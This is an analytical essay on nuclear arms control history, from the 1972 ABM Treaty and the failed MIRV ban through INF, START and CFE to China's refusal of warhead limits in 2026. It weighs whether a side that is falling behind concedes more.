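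Nitze foresaw a problem with the bargain. He wanted to negotiate limits and reductions together because he expected Congress to lose interest in Safeguard once there was an interim agreement, which would leave the United States with little to offer for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. By 1974 Kissinger was privately considering giving up a new bomber or submarine programme in exchange for further Soviet concessions.

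### The treaty's terms

The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of July 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow defence. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut down its site there in 1976, less than a year after declaring it fully operational.

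A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test of a component would have been a violation. Laird and Packard opposed it because they wanted to keep testing, even if this made Soviet cheating harder to detect. The treaty therefore allowed tests at specified ranges. It banned testing and deploying certain new technologies, but not research that stopped short of testing. It had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". Officials in the Defense Department and on the National Security Council staff had insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegation thought unnecessary.

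### The brief chance to ban MIRVs

Timing mattered more for a MIRV ban than for an ABM treaty. Satellites and radar could detect the flight tests that a country needed to develop MIRVs. Once it had finished testing, its rival could not tell from a distance whether a missile in a silo carried one warhead or three. Verifying a ban would then require inspecting the missiles themselves, which the Soviet Union refused to allow.

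The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on Minuteman missiles and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. In April 1969 Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, urged Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing on both sides. Kissinger advised Nixon that this would restrict his choices in the coming talks.

Smith went further with a plan he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the number of land-based missile launchers and banned ABM systems and MIRVs. He argued that without Soviet defences to overcome, the United States would lose its main reason for building MIRVs. He also told the National Security Council that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Two of Kissinger's staff found the plan attractive, as did Laird for a few months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected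 that a moratorium relied on trusting an unpredictable adversary.

Nixon sided with the Joint Chiefs. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue he really wanted to hold firm on, and he did not let Smith's delegation raise them in Helsinki. The Soviet delegates did not raise them either, perhaps because they expected Congress to force the Americans to do so. The two governments first exchanged proposals in April 1970.

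| MIRV proposals, April 1970 | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on each other's territory | Required | None |

Each side's proposal protected its own position. Under the American terms, the Soviet Union could not have tested a MIRV. The United States had almost completed its tests and could have kept manufacturing MIRVs, ready to install if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet terms would have stopped the Americans from using their lead while letting Soviet engineers test until they caught up. The United States could not have verified the Soviet proposal's ban on production without inspectors.

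Kieninger concludes that the White House designed its proposed ban on multiple warheads to fail. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for a halt to new offensive and defensive deployments, so Nixon needed to offer something. According to Kieninger, Kissinger added the inspection requirement because he knew that the Soviet Union would reject it. The State Department, ACDA, an outside advisory committee under John McCloy and Kissinger's own scientific advisers all thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. But the demand was not only a pretext, because the Joint Chiefs had been asking for inspectors since 1967, before the talks began.

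A sincere American proposal might also have failed. By June 1969 the CIA had detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, and a test ban would have frozen the Soviet Union far behind. Nitze nevertheless thought a MIRV ban or testing moratorium would serve Soviet interests. The chance of Soviet agreement was probably highest in early 1969, when the United States had run only a few tests. After the Americans finished testing in the summer of 1970, a test ban alone would have left them the only side with a proven system, so Soviet leaders had good reason to refuse it.

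### When the lead became a worry

Nixon's choice differed from the British navy's traditional policy of avoiding inventions that would make its own ships obsolete. MIRVs threatened the roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles that the United States kept in fixed silos. Officials understood this danger before the talks began, as McNamara had warned in January 1968 that accurate MIRVs on the Soviet SS-9 could destroy these missiles.

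In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year Interim Agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. By March 1973 Kissinger was much less confident. He told Alexis Johnson, the new head of the American delegation, that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". He added that equality would not solve the problem, because equally good MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again".

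The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974. It soon added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, and some American intelligence projections showed it reaching 14,000 by the mid-1980s. By 1975 it had deployed the SS-18, a heavy missile that American officials feared could destroy Minuteman silos in a first strike. Nitze thought that an American president who believed such an attack was possible might back down in a crisis, even if the Soviet Union was not planning one.

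Kissinger later sought the MIRV limits that he had earlier avoided. In May 1973 he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with MIRVs on such missiles. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. In March 1974 he offered the Soviet Union a higher total of missiles in exchange for fewer with MIRVs, but Brezhnev wanted equal MIRV limits. That November Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 launchers with MIRVs for each side. Soviet missiles could carry more warheads, so the equal ceiling on launchers did not ensure equal numbers of warheads. The understanding did not become a treaty under Ford.

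The American lead in multiple warheads lasted about four years, from the end of testing to the first Soviet deployment. A limit would have helped the United States most while it was ahead, but its lead gave Nixon a reason to reject one. By the time the expected balance had moved against the United States, Soviet leaders were no longer willing to stop.

### Stability or advantage?

Many scholars have treated the ABM Treaty as an agreement between two governments that accepted the need to remain vulnerable to retaliation. Some documents support this view. In June 1970 four of Kissinger's scientific advisers recommended a complete ABM ban as the cheapest, simplest and most stable option. Smith and Rogers argued similarly within the administration, and Kissinger told senators in 1972 that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to build a defence that could blunt retaliation.

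Maurer (2022) uses newly opened archives to argue in *Competitive arms control* that American leaders also used the talks to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. Other recent historians agree. In Cameron's summary of their case, Washington tried to limit the number of Soviet weapons while leaving its own advanced technology unrestricted, including the accurate weapons that Schelling and Halperin considered most dangerous.

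Their best evidence comes from private documents. In May 1969 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". In July 1970 Packard, who wanted to limit Soviet defences, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept an ABM system around its capital. A complete ban on ABM systems would have removed that justification. Laird later told Nixon that under the 1972 agreements the United States could stay ahead by making Minuteman more accurate at very little cost.

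The failure to limit MIRVs is hard to reconcile with the stability account, because Nixon and Kissinger protected the programme despite repeated warnings that MIRVs would encourage first strikes. The ABM Treaty is harder to reconcile with the pursuit of advantage. Maurer's first rule for American negotiators is to avoid limiting technologies in which the United States has a decisive lead, and he gives missile defence as an example.

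*The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty bought the United States time. Congress would not fund a system comparable to the one the Soviet Union might build, so limits held the Soviet Union back while American engineers continued testing at Kwajalein, in the Pacific. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue" ABM technology and study deployments that later agreements might permit or that might otherwise become necessary. His testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, because the treaty needed the senators' support and some of them wanted reassurance that it would not restrict the United States permanently. The Defense Department's private demands for unequal sites are more reliable evidence of its aims, but Nixon overruled them.

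*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the treaty as a compromise between officials who wanted a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon and others who wanted a temporary limit on a rival. This fits the record better than either motive alone, but the pursuit of advantage explains more of why the United States limited defences and not MIRVs. It needed new bases to use its lead in defences, and Congress might refuse to fund them, whereas it could use its lead in MIRVs just by putting new warheads on missiles it already had.

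Maurer and Kieninger agree that Nixon sought an advantage through MIRVs but judge the results differently. Maurer argues that ceilings on launchers helped the United States by preventing the Soviet Union from answering better American weapons with more missiles, though he accepts that larger Soviet missiles offset American improvements for a time. Kieninger calls the decision not to limit MIRVs a mistake because Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. The fears of the 1970s support Kieninger, while Maurer's argument depends more on reductions that the Soviet Union accepted in 1991.

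### Why the United States left in 2002

The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative challenged its limits in the 1980s, but the new technologies were not ready for deployment. By the late 1990s, many American supporters of missile defence thought they were ready. They also worried about smaller hostile countries, which American officials called "rogue states", acquiring long-range missiles.

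President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited defence, but Russia would not agree. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, Bush also wanted a limited defence, though a larger one than Clinton had proposed.

The new missile threats explain why Clinton and Bush both wanted a missile defence, and only a small one. They do not fully explain Bush's withdrawal from the treaty, because Clinton faced much the same threats and tried to keep the treaty in a modified form. After Russia refused to modify it, Bush had to choose between the defence and the treaty, and the change in the balance since 1972 made that choice easier. In 1972 the treaty had restrained a Soviet programme that Congress might not have paid to match. By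 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had far less money for a race in either defences or missiles, so the United States had much less to fear from ending the limits.

Strategic parity remained. Russia still had thousands of long-range warheads, far more than a limited American defence could stop, so Bush's decision to leave the treaty did not depend on believing that the United States could escape Russian retaliation. The biggest change was in the expected balance if both sides were free to build. That change probably explains why the United States could accept the consequences of leaving, while better technology and the missiles of smaller states explain why it wanted to leave then.

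The withdrawal fits Maurer's view that some officials had always regarded the treaty as temporary, but it doesn't show that they had planned for this outcome. Laird and Packard expected American technology to improve and hoped that Congress would become more generous. Their documents from 1969 to 1972 concern a Soviet Union that was growing stronger. Its collapse did more than either technology or Congress to remove the original reason for restraint.

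## Does the side that is losing ground concede more?

The Soviet Union made its largest arms concessions between 1987 and 1991, just before it collapsed. Many American officials concluded that pressure works. In their view, the Soviet Union gave way because the United States built new weapons and the Soviet Union saw that it was losing the race. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Donald Trump's arms control envoy, said that the United States knew how to spend an adversary "into oblivion". Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, disputes this reading of the Cold War treaties. The evidence on whether pressure brings a rival to the talks differs from the evidence on whether it makes the rival concede more once there.

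### From the SS-20 to the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a three-warhead missile that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. Brookings (2016) describes a growing Soviet advantage in intermediate-range missiles. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. In 1979 it decided both to deploy American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles and to offer talks on limiting such weapons.

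The two governments then rejected each other's offers for several years. President Jimmy Carter's administration proposed equal limits. The Soviet Union proposed a freeze in Europe, which would have let it keep its SS-20s while NATO deployed nothing. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option": NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union eliminated the SS-20 and two older types. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, this put Soviet leaders in a dilemma, because they feared the American missiles but did not want to give up their own.

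According to the US Department of Defense, Soviet negotiators suggested limiting each side to 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, and counting British and French forces in the Western total. Nitze, by then negotiating for Reagan, also tried an informal compromise. ADST, an American diplomatic history association, calls it a failed attempt in *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016).

The United States began deploying its missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November. The two sides held no talks on these missiles in 1984, while the United States kept deploying them in West Germany, Italy and Britain. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to parallel talks on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons, and defence and space. ACDA's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987) dates their start to 12 March 1985, a day after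 Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader.

Between October 1986 and June 1987 Gorbachev made increasingly large offers. He first proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia. He then offered to eliminate Soviet shorter-range missiles as well, and finally accepted a worldwide ban on both kinds. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

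The United States destroyed 846 missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many, 1,846 according to ADST or about 1,750 according to Woolf.

### What the American missiles explain

The main reason for crediting American pressure is that the treaty closely matched Reagan's 1981 demand. Woolf quotes two versions of this argument. Maurer wrote that the deployment compelled the Soviet Union to accept the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated the New START treaty, attributed Soviet acceptance to the threat of a strike without warning on command centres in Moscow. Soviet intermediate-range missiles posed no such threat to Washington. So although the Soviet Union had more missiles, it was also more exposed to them, and it could gain from a ban that required it to give up more weapons.

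The deployment also gave the United States more to trade. In 1981 Reagan asked the Soviet Union to destroy existing missiles in return for cancelling a planned American deployment. Soviet leaders could hope that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without any Soviet concession. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, and only an agreement was likely to remove them.

However, the first Soviet response to the deployment was to leave the talks. Woolf therefore argues that the missiles probably would not have produced an agreement without the change of leader. This argument is persuasive about the final terms but less so about the return to talks, because the Soviet government agreed to return two months before Gorbachev took power. Soviet leaders may have returned because the walkout had failed to stop the deployment. They may also have wanted to restrain Reagan's new missile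 defence programme, which the talks on defence and space would cover.

### What Gorbachev's aims explain

Gorbachev gave up more than he needed to if his only aim was to remove the Pershing II from Europe. His first proposal would have done that and left the Soviet Union with some SS-20s in Asia. The final treaty eliminated those too, along with the shorter-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, he even agreed to eliminate the Oka, which the Soviet Union had only recently deployed.

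Gorbachev had already shown wider aims in January 1986, when he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). His later concessions are evidence that he meant at least part of it.

Soviet leaders also thought the missiles had less military value than their number suggests. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Yegor Ligachev, a senior member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told his colleagues that cutting medium-range missiles would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defence. He was arguing for the concession, so he had a reason to play down any harm to Soviet defence. But if his colleagues agreed, they weren't giving up security under pressure.

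Economic strain is a rival explanation. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, which would have given him a reason to seek cuts whether or not the United States had deployed its missiles.

The deployment probably gave the United States something to trade and the Soviet Union a reason to want both sides' missiles banned. Gorbachev's aims better explain why the ban was so broad and why he accepted such unequal cuts. An older Soviet leadership might eventually have settled for lower, equal numbers in Europe.

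### Did missile defence bring concessions or delay them?

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against long-range missiles, in March 1983. SDI is a useful test of whether fear of a future technology produces concessions, because the Soviet Union faced no working system.

Gorbachev and Reagan discussed very deep nuclear cuts at their summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. But Gorbachev made progress on every kind of nuclear weapon conditional on restricting SDI research to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan called this package a major step backward and said its purpose was to kill SDI.

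Fear of SDI may have made Gorbachev offer more at Reykjavik, but it also made him unwilling to sign without the limits he wanted on the program. The two effects are hard to separate, because SDI was already under way when he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986. The summit is clearer evidence that the fear delayed agreement than that it produced concessions. Politburo notes held by the National Security Archive show that by 30 October Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research. By then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to damage Reagan and remove some of the aides who had supported the Reykjavik proposals.

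In February 1987 Gorbachev "untied the package", allowing the INF talks to proceed without an agreement on SDI, even though a speaker in the Politburo discussion had warned that the Americans would use delay to gain time for SDI. The two governments signed the INF Treaty ten months later, with the dispute over SDI still unresolved.

Nixon traded limits on Safeguard for Soviet concessions in 1972, but Reagan wanted to keep SDI. A government can use a future weapon as a bargaining chip only if it is willing to give the weapon up. Otherwise, the rival's fear of the weapon may make agreement harder.

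### Why START took nine years

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) took much longer. Talks began in 1982, stopped when the Soviet Union walked out in 1983, and resumed in 1985. The two governments signed on 31 July 1991. Each could deploy up to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The treaty also limited each side to 1,540 warheads on heavy land-based missiles, which halved the number of warheads on Soviet SS-18s.

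The last provision was a major Soviet concession, because the SS-18 was the missile that American officials had feared since the 1970s. Supporters of Reagan's military build-up credit it with producing the treaty. American defence spending rose 34%, from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986. But Woolf points out that START made no progress while the budget was rising. It started to advance in 1986, when spending had levelled off and Gorbachev was in power.

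A delayed effect remains possible, since new missiles and submarines enter service years after Congress funds them. But the new weapons also slowed the talks, because negotiators spent much of the final years deciding how to limit and count them. Reagan's administration had defended the MX, a large new American missile, as a bargaining chip. START I did not restrict it, and Woolf found no evidence that the administration had planned to cancel it.

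The next treaty, START II, fits the pressure argument better. The United States and Russia signed it in January 1993 after less than a year of negotiations. At the time, Russia could not afford to maintain the forces it had inherited. The treaty would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with MIRVs. Russia would have lost all its SS-18s, while the United States would have given up the MX, which the Pentagon no longer valued highly.

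Russia's weakness helped lead it to sign START II, but the treaty never entered into force. Russian officials soon worried that they could not afford the new missiles they needed to maintain their forces under the treaty. NATO's enlargement and its war over Kosovo in 1999 added to Russian resentment. Russia withdrew from START II in 2002, after the United States left the ABM Treaty. It kept its SS-18s and later developed a new missile with ten warheads to replace them. A weak state may accept terms that it will reject once it has other options, which is a version of the commitment problem.

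### Equal ceilings for unequal armies

In November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact had the larger forces and, as Lippert records, had to remove or destroy far more equipment than NATO.

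When the Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings, it gave up a position it had defended for years. In earlier talks it had asked for equal reductions instead of equal forces. Suppose one alliance has 30,000 tanks and the other has 20,000. If each cuts 5,000, they are left with 25,000 and 15,000, and the larger force's relative lead grows. A common ceiling of 20,000 takes 10,000 tanks from the larger force and none from the smaller.

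Lippert gives several reasons. Soviet leaders thought the balance was dangerous and wanted to save money, and their strategic nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Tank counts also overstated their advantage, because NATO was developing plans to strike deep behind the front. The treaty counted old and new weapons equally, which suited NATO because it had better equipment, and NATO kept naval forces out of the treaty.

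ECFR argues that present-day Russia will not accept arms control while it has a military advantage. The treaty is a counterexample to that argument as a general rule, but it is less clear that the side with the advantage was confident when it made concessions. Communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen in 1989, so the Soviet Union could no longer rely on its allies' forces. It had also announced cuts of its own before the treaty. The Warsaw Pact still had the military advantage, but it was falling apart, and its members might not have kept some of the weapons they gave up.

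The CFE Treaty supports the claim that a side losing ground may concede more. But much of the Soviet decline came from political change within the Warsaw Pact, so the treaty is weaker evidence that a rival can win such concessions by building more weapons.

### What the comparative studies found

A single treaty cannot separate pressure from everything else that changed at the same time. Three studies compare several cases.

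| Study | Cases | Method | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lippert | 29 European agreements, 1919–2015 | Scores three conditions and checks whether the stronger side accepted a relative loss | A loss is more likely when the stronger side is short of resources |
| Bonin | 37 periods in relations between nuclear rivals, 1949–2010 | Compares five conditions with the level of arms control in each period | Nuclear parity is often necessary but not sufficient |
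| Woolf | Four treaties: ABM, INF, START I and START II | Reviews the history of each negotiation | New American weapons were not the sole cause, and may sometimes have been unnecessary |

Lippert predicts that a stronger side will accept a relative loss if it is short of resources and sees either the wider world as stable or the military balance as unstable. The prediction was right in 23 of the 29 cases. In his table, the stronger side accepted a loss in five of the nine cases where it was short of resources, but in only two of the other 20. One of those two was the 1935 agreement that let Germany's navy grow from 14% to 35% of Britain's. The scores depend on judgement. For example, Lippert classes the wider world as stable for the Soviet side in 1990, although Soviet leaders had just watched allied governments fall.

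Bonin's *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* includes rivals that never reached an agreement. He treats each pair of leaders, such as Reagan and Gorbachev from 1984 to 1989, as a separate period. He measures nuclear balance by dividing the smaller arsenal by the larger and rounding the result. He scores arms control as 0 if there was none, 0.6 for measures that restrained weapons or made them more transparent, and 1 for reductions. In the table, a score of 0.6 or more counts as balance on the first measure and as arms control on the second.

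| Periods | Arms control | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces roughly balanced | 14 | 1 |
| Nuclear forces unbalanced | 2 | 20 |

The two exceptions with unbalanced forces are the periods when Khrushchev dealt with Eisenhower and Kennedy, which produced a pause in nuclear testing and the 1963 test ban. To test whether balance was necessary for arms control, Bonin takes the lower of the two scores in each case and adds these up. The total is 11.4, compared with 13.8 for the arms control scores. The ratio is 0.83, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for calling a condition necessary. He also found that large limits and reductions tended to require some agreement on nuclear doctrine, such as when a country would use its weapons first.

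The 37 periods are not independent, so these results support parity less strongly than they appear to. All 14 periods with both balance and arms control come from two rivalries, one between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia and the other between India and Pakistan. China was a party in 18 of the 20 periods with neither. Anything else that distinguishes China from the other nuclear powers could produce much the same table. Arms control can also cause parity, since the United States and the Soviet Union spent years under treaties that kept their forces close to equal.

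The studies also measure the balance differently. Lippert counts the INF Treaty as a case in which the stronger side gave up its lead, because the Soviet Union had more intermediate-range missiles. Bonin counts the same period as balanced, because the United States and the Soviet Union had similar numbers of long-range missiles and bombers.

### The offers that governments refused

Lippert and Woolf choose their cases from agreements that governments signed, which creates a selection problem. In an invented example, governments accept 15 of 60 offers made at parity and 5 of 20 made when they are unequal. They accept a quarter of the offers in each situation, so parity makes no difference. But a list of treaties leaves out the 60 refusals, and parity seems to help because 15 of the 20 treaties were signed at parity.

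Lippert excludes proposals because their terms might have changed before signing and because the number of possible agreements is almost unlimited. Those are reasonable grounds for a study of what agreements contain, but its results alone cannot show what causes agreement. Woolf discusses refused offers in her four cases, but all four ended in a signed treaty. *To Arms Control or Not* includes only one naval race without negotiations.

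Bonin includes periods without agreements, but this only partly solves the problem because he records only the highest level of arms control in each period. He scores 1981 to 1984 at 0.6 because the two governments still observed earlier limits, even though the Soviet Union walked out of both sets of nuclear talks. He gives the Reagan and Gorbachev period the maximum score despite the failure at Reykjavik.

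A fair test would include at least these refused offers.

| Offer | Refused by | Position of the side that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union | Behind: no atomic bomb |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Soviet Union | Behind in long-range missiles |
| Equal limits on intermediate-range missiles, about 1980 | Soviet Union | Ahead in those missiles |
| Freeze on medium-range weapons in Europe, about 1980 | United States | Behind in those missiles |
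| Zero option, 1981 | Soviet Union | Ahead in those missiles |
| Ceiling of 300 that counted British and French forces, early 1980s | United States | Behind in those missiles |
| Equal reductions in conventional forces, before CFE | NATO | Behind in numbers |
| Reykjavik package, 1986 | United States | Roughly level in long-range missiles and bombers |

Governments refused these offers when they were behind, ahead and level. Each offer would have required the side that refused it either to accept an inferior position or to give up an advantage, so researchers testing the effect of the balance have to record the terms as well. They also have to identify offers that their sponsors expected to fail. Few people expected the Soviet Union to agree to eliminate all its SS-20 missiles, for example, so its refusal in 1981 is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted a more moderate offer.

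The Soviet Union refused the zero option in 1981 and accepted a broader version in 1987. It had more intermediate-range missiles than the United States both times, so its numerical lead cannot explain the change. By 1987 the United States had deployed its missiles in Europe and Gorbachev had come to power. A case in which only one of those things had changed would show more about which mattered.

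## Why has China refused nuclear limits while it has the smaller arsenal?

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, is building more, and refuses to negotiate limits on them. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it rejected a missile freeze in 1964. It agreed to talks four years later, when it had nearly caught up in land-based missiles. China is therefore the best current test of whether a state with fewer weapons waits for parity before negotiating limits. Bonin's comparison of nuclear rivals cannot answer this question, because most of his cases without arms control involve China.

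### How far behind is China?

The table gives estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Nuclear warheads | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for military use | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Including retired warheads | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
| China's usable warheads as a share of the rival's | – | 17% | 14% |

China does not publish how many warheads it has. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that it had added about 20 in a year. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) still put the total at about 620 in July. The figure for usable American warheads comes from a summary of SIPRI's data in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. The totals that include retired warheads come from UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament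 talks unfair*.

The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To get there, China would have to add about 95 a year from January 2026, almost five times the latest rate. The Pentagon earlier projected about 1,500 by 2035 but has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues consider that growth possible but point out that American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

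Although China has the smaller arsenal, it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either rival, according to Kristensen and Korda. The July estimate was 475, of which just over 300 may have missiles. On this measure China has passed the point at which the Soviet Union agreed to talks. If it is waiting for parity, it must be counting something else, such as warheads or loaded missiles.

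### Why Beijing wants the largest arsenals cut first

The Chinese government set out its position in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, though the white paper does little to explain the build-up.

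Among other arguments, Beijing says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special responsibility to disarm and should keep making "drastic and substantive reductions". That phrase does not specify how far the United States would have to cut before China joined in.

China's other argument is about the purpose of its nuclear forces. It promises never to use nuclear weapons first and says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. It argues that nuclear powers' forces and policies differ too much for one set of measures to reduce nuclear risks to suit them all. On this view, a force meant only for retaliation should not face the same rules as one that might strike first.

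China's practice partly supports this argument. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had deployed at most 34 warheads in January 2026 and kept the rest in storage, away from their missiles. But China has never defined its minimum, and its policy has not stopped it from building about 350 new missile silos. Other governments also cannot verify a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon thinks that China would probably consider using them first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule.

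### Invitations since 2019

The United States has sought nuclear limits covering China and Russia since Trump's first term. According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the effort has made no tangible progress. Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control with President Joe Biden's administration in November 2023, in the first consultation of its kind. China suspended the talks in 2024, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

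New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The United States can now put more warheads on its existing missiles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that American advocates of nuclear weapons want it to do so in response to China's deployments. If governments accept limits because they fear the future, the treaty's expiry gave China more reason to negotiate.

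Chinese and American officials talked quietly on the sidelines of international meetings in 2026, but about an alleged Chinese nuclear test rather than limits. In February Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting the test in June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban had detected two small seismic events near China's test site on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause. Scripps News reports that the Chinese side also suggested visits to each other's nuclear sites, including the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

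In July China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, the US State Department again asked for substantive talks on arms control and for regular notice of launches. Trump pressed Xi Jinping, China's leader, for three-way talks when they met in September, and Xi replied that the American and Russian arsenals were larger. In October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said it would be neither fair nor reasonable for China to join disarmament talks. But that month, according to Sputnik, the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, especially by respecting China's key interests.

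Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not agree to limit their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. The omission is weak evidence that China's position has changed, because its foreign ministry had defended that position a month earlier.

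### Restraints China has accepted

China has accepted other restraints while it was behind. According to the encyclopedia entry *China and weapons of mass destruction*, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after 45 tests. China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and China warned the United States and several other countries before testing an intercontinental missile in September 2024. It also calls on the other nuclear powers to abandon policies that allow them to use nuclear weapons first.

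None of these measures limits the number of Chinese warheads or launchers, or requires China to reveal where they are. Some favour China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as one of only five nuclear-weapon states. A general ban on first use would match China's declared policy but require the United States to give up an option it has kept.

The test ban limits China more than the other restraints do, because China would probably need more tests to develop very different warheads. Like the Soviet Union in 1963, China accepted a limit on how it could improve its weapons while it was behind in numbers. The example is weaker than the Soviet one, because China has not ratified the treaty and the United States disputes China's compliance.

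### What inspectors could reveal

Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose a state to attack applies strongly to a small force that depends on concealment. China has 320 silos in three new missile fields, and the Pentagon thinks that just over 100 of them contain missiles. An attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would need 640 warheads if it did not know which silos were loaded, but only 200 if inspectors had identified 100 loaded silos. Inspections would not reduce the number needed in this way if every silo were loaded.

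Mobile missiles depend on concealment even more. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all of China's launchers, because China can disperse them in tunnels across vast mountain areas. In a hypothetical case where inspections let an attacker find and destroy 80% of a country's mobile missiles, a country with 1,000 would have 200 left, but one with 100 would have only 20. The larger force might still be able to do unacceptable damage when the smaller one could not.

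A limit on warheads would be particularly awkward for China because it keeps most of its warheads in storage, so inspectors would have to visit the few sites that hold much of the arsenal. In its white paper, China treats openness about intentions and policies, which would not require such visits, as more useful than openness about numbers. The reported idea of visiting laboratories is consistent with this position because those visits need not reveal where any missiles are.

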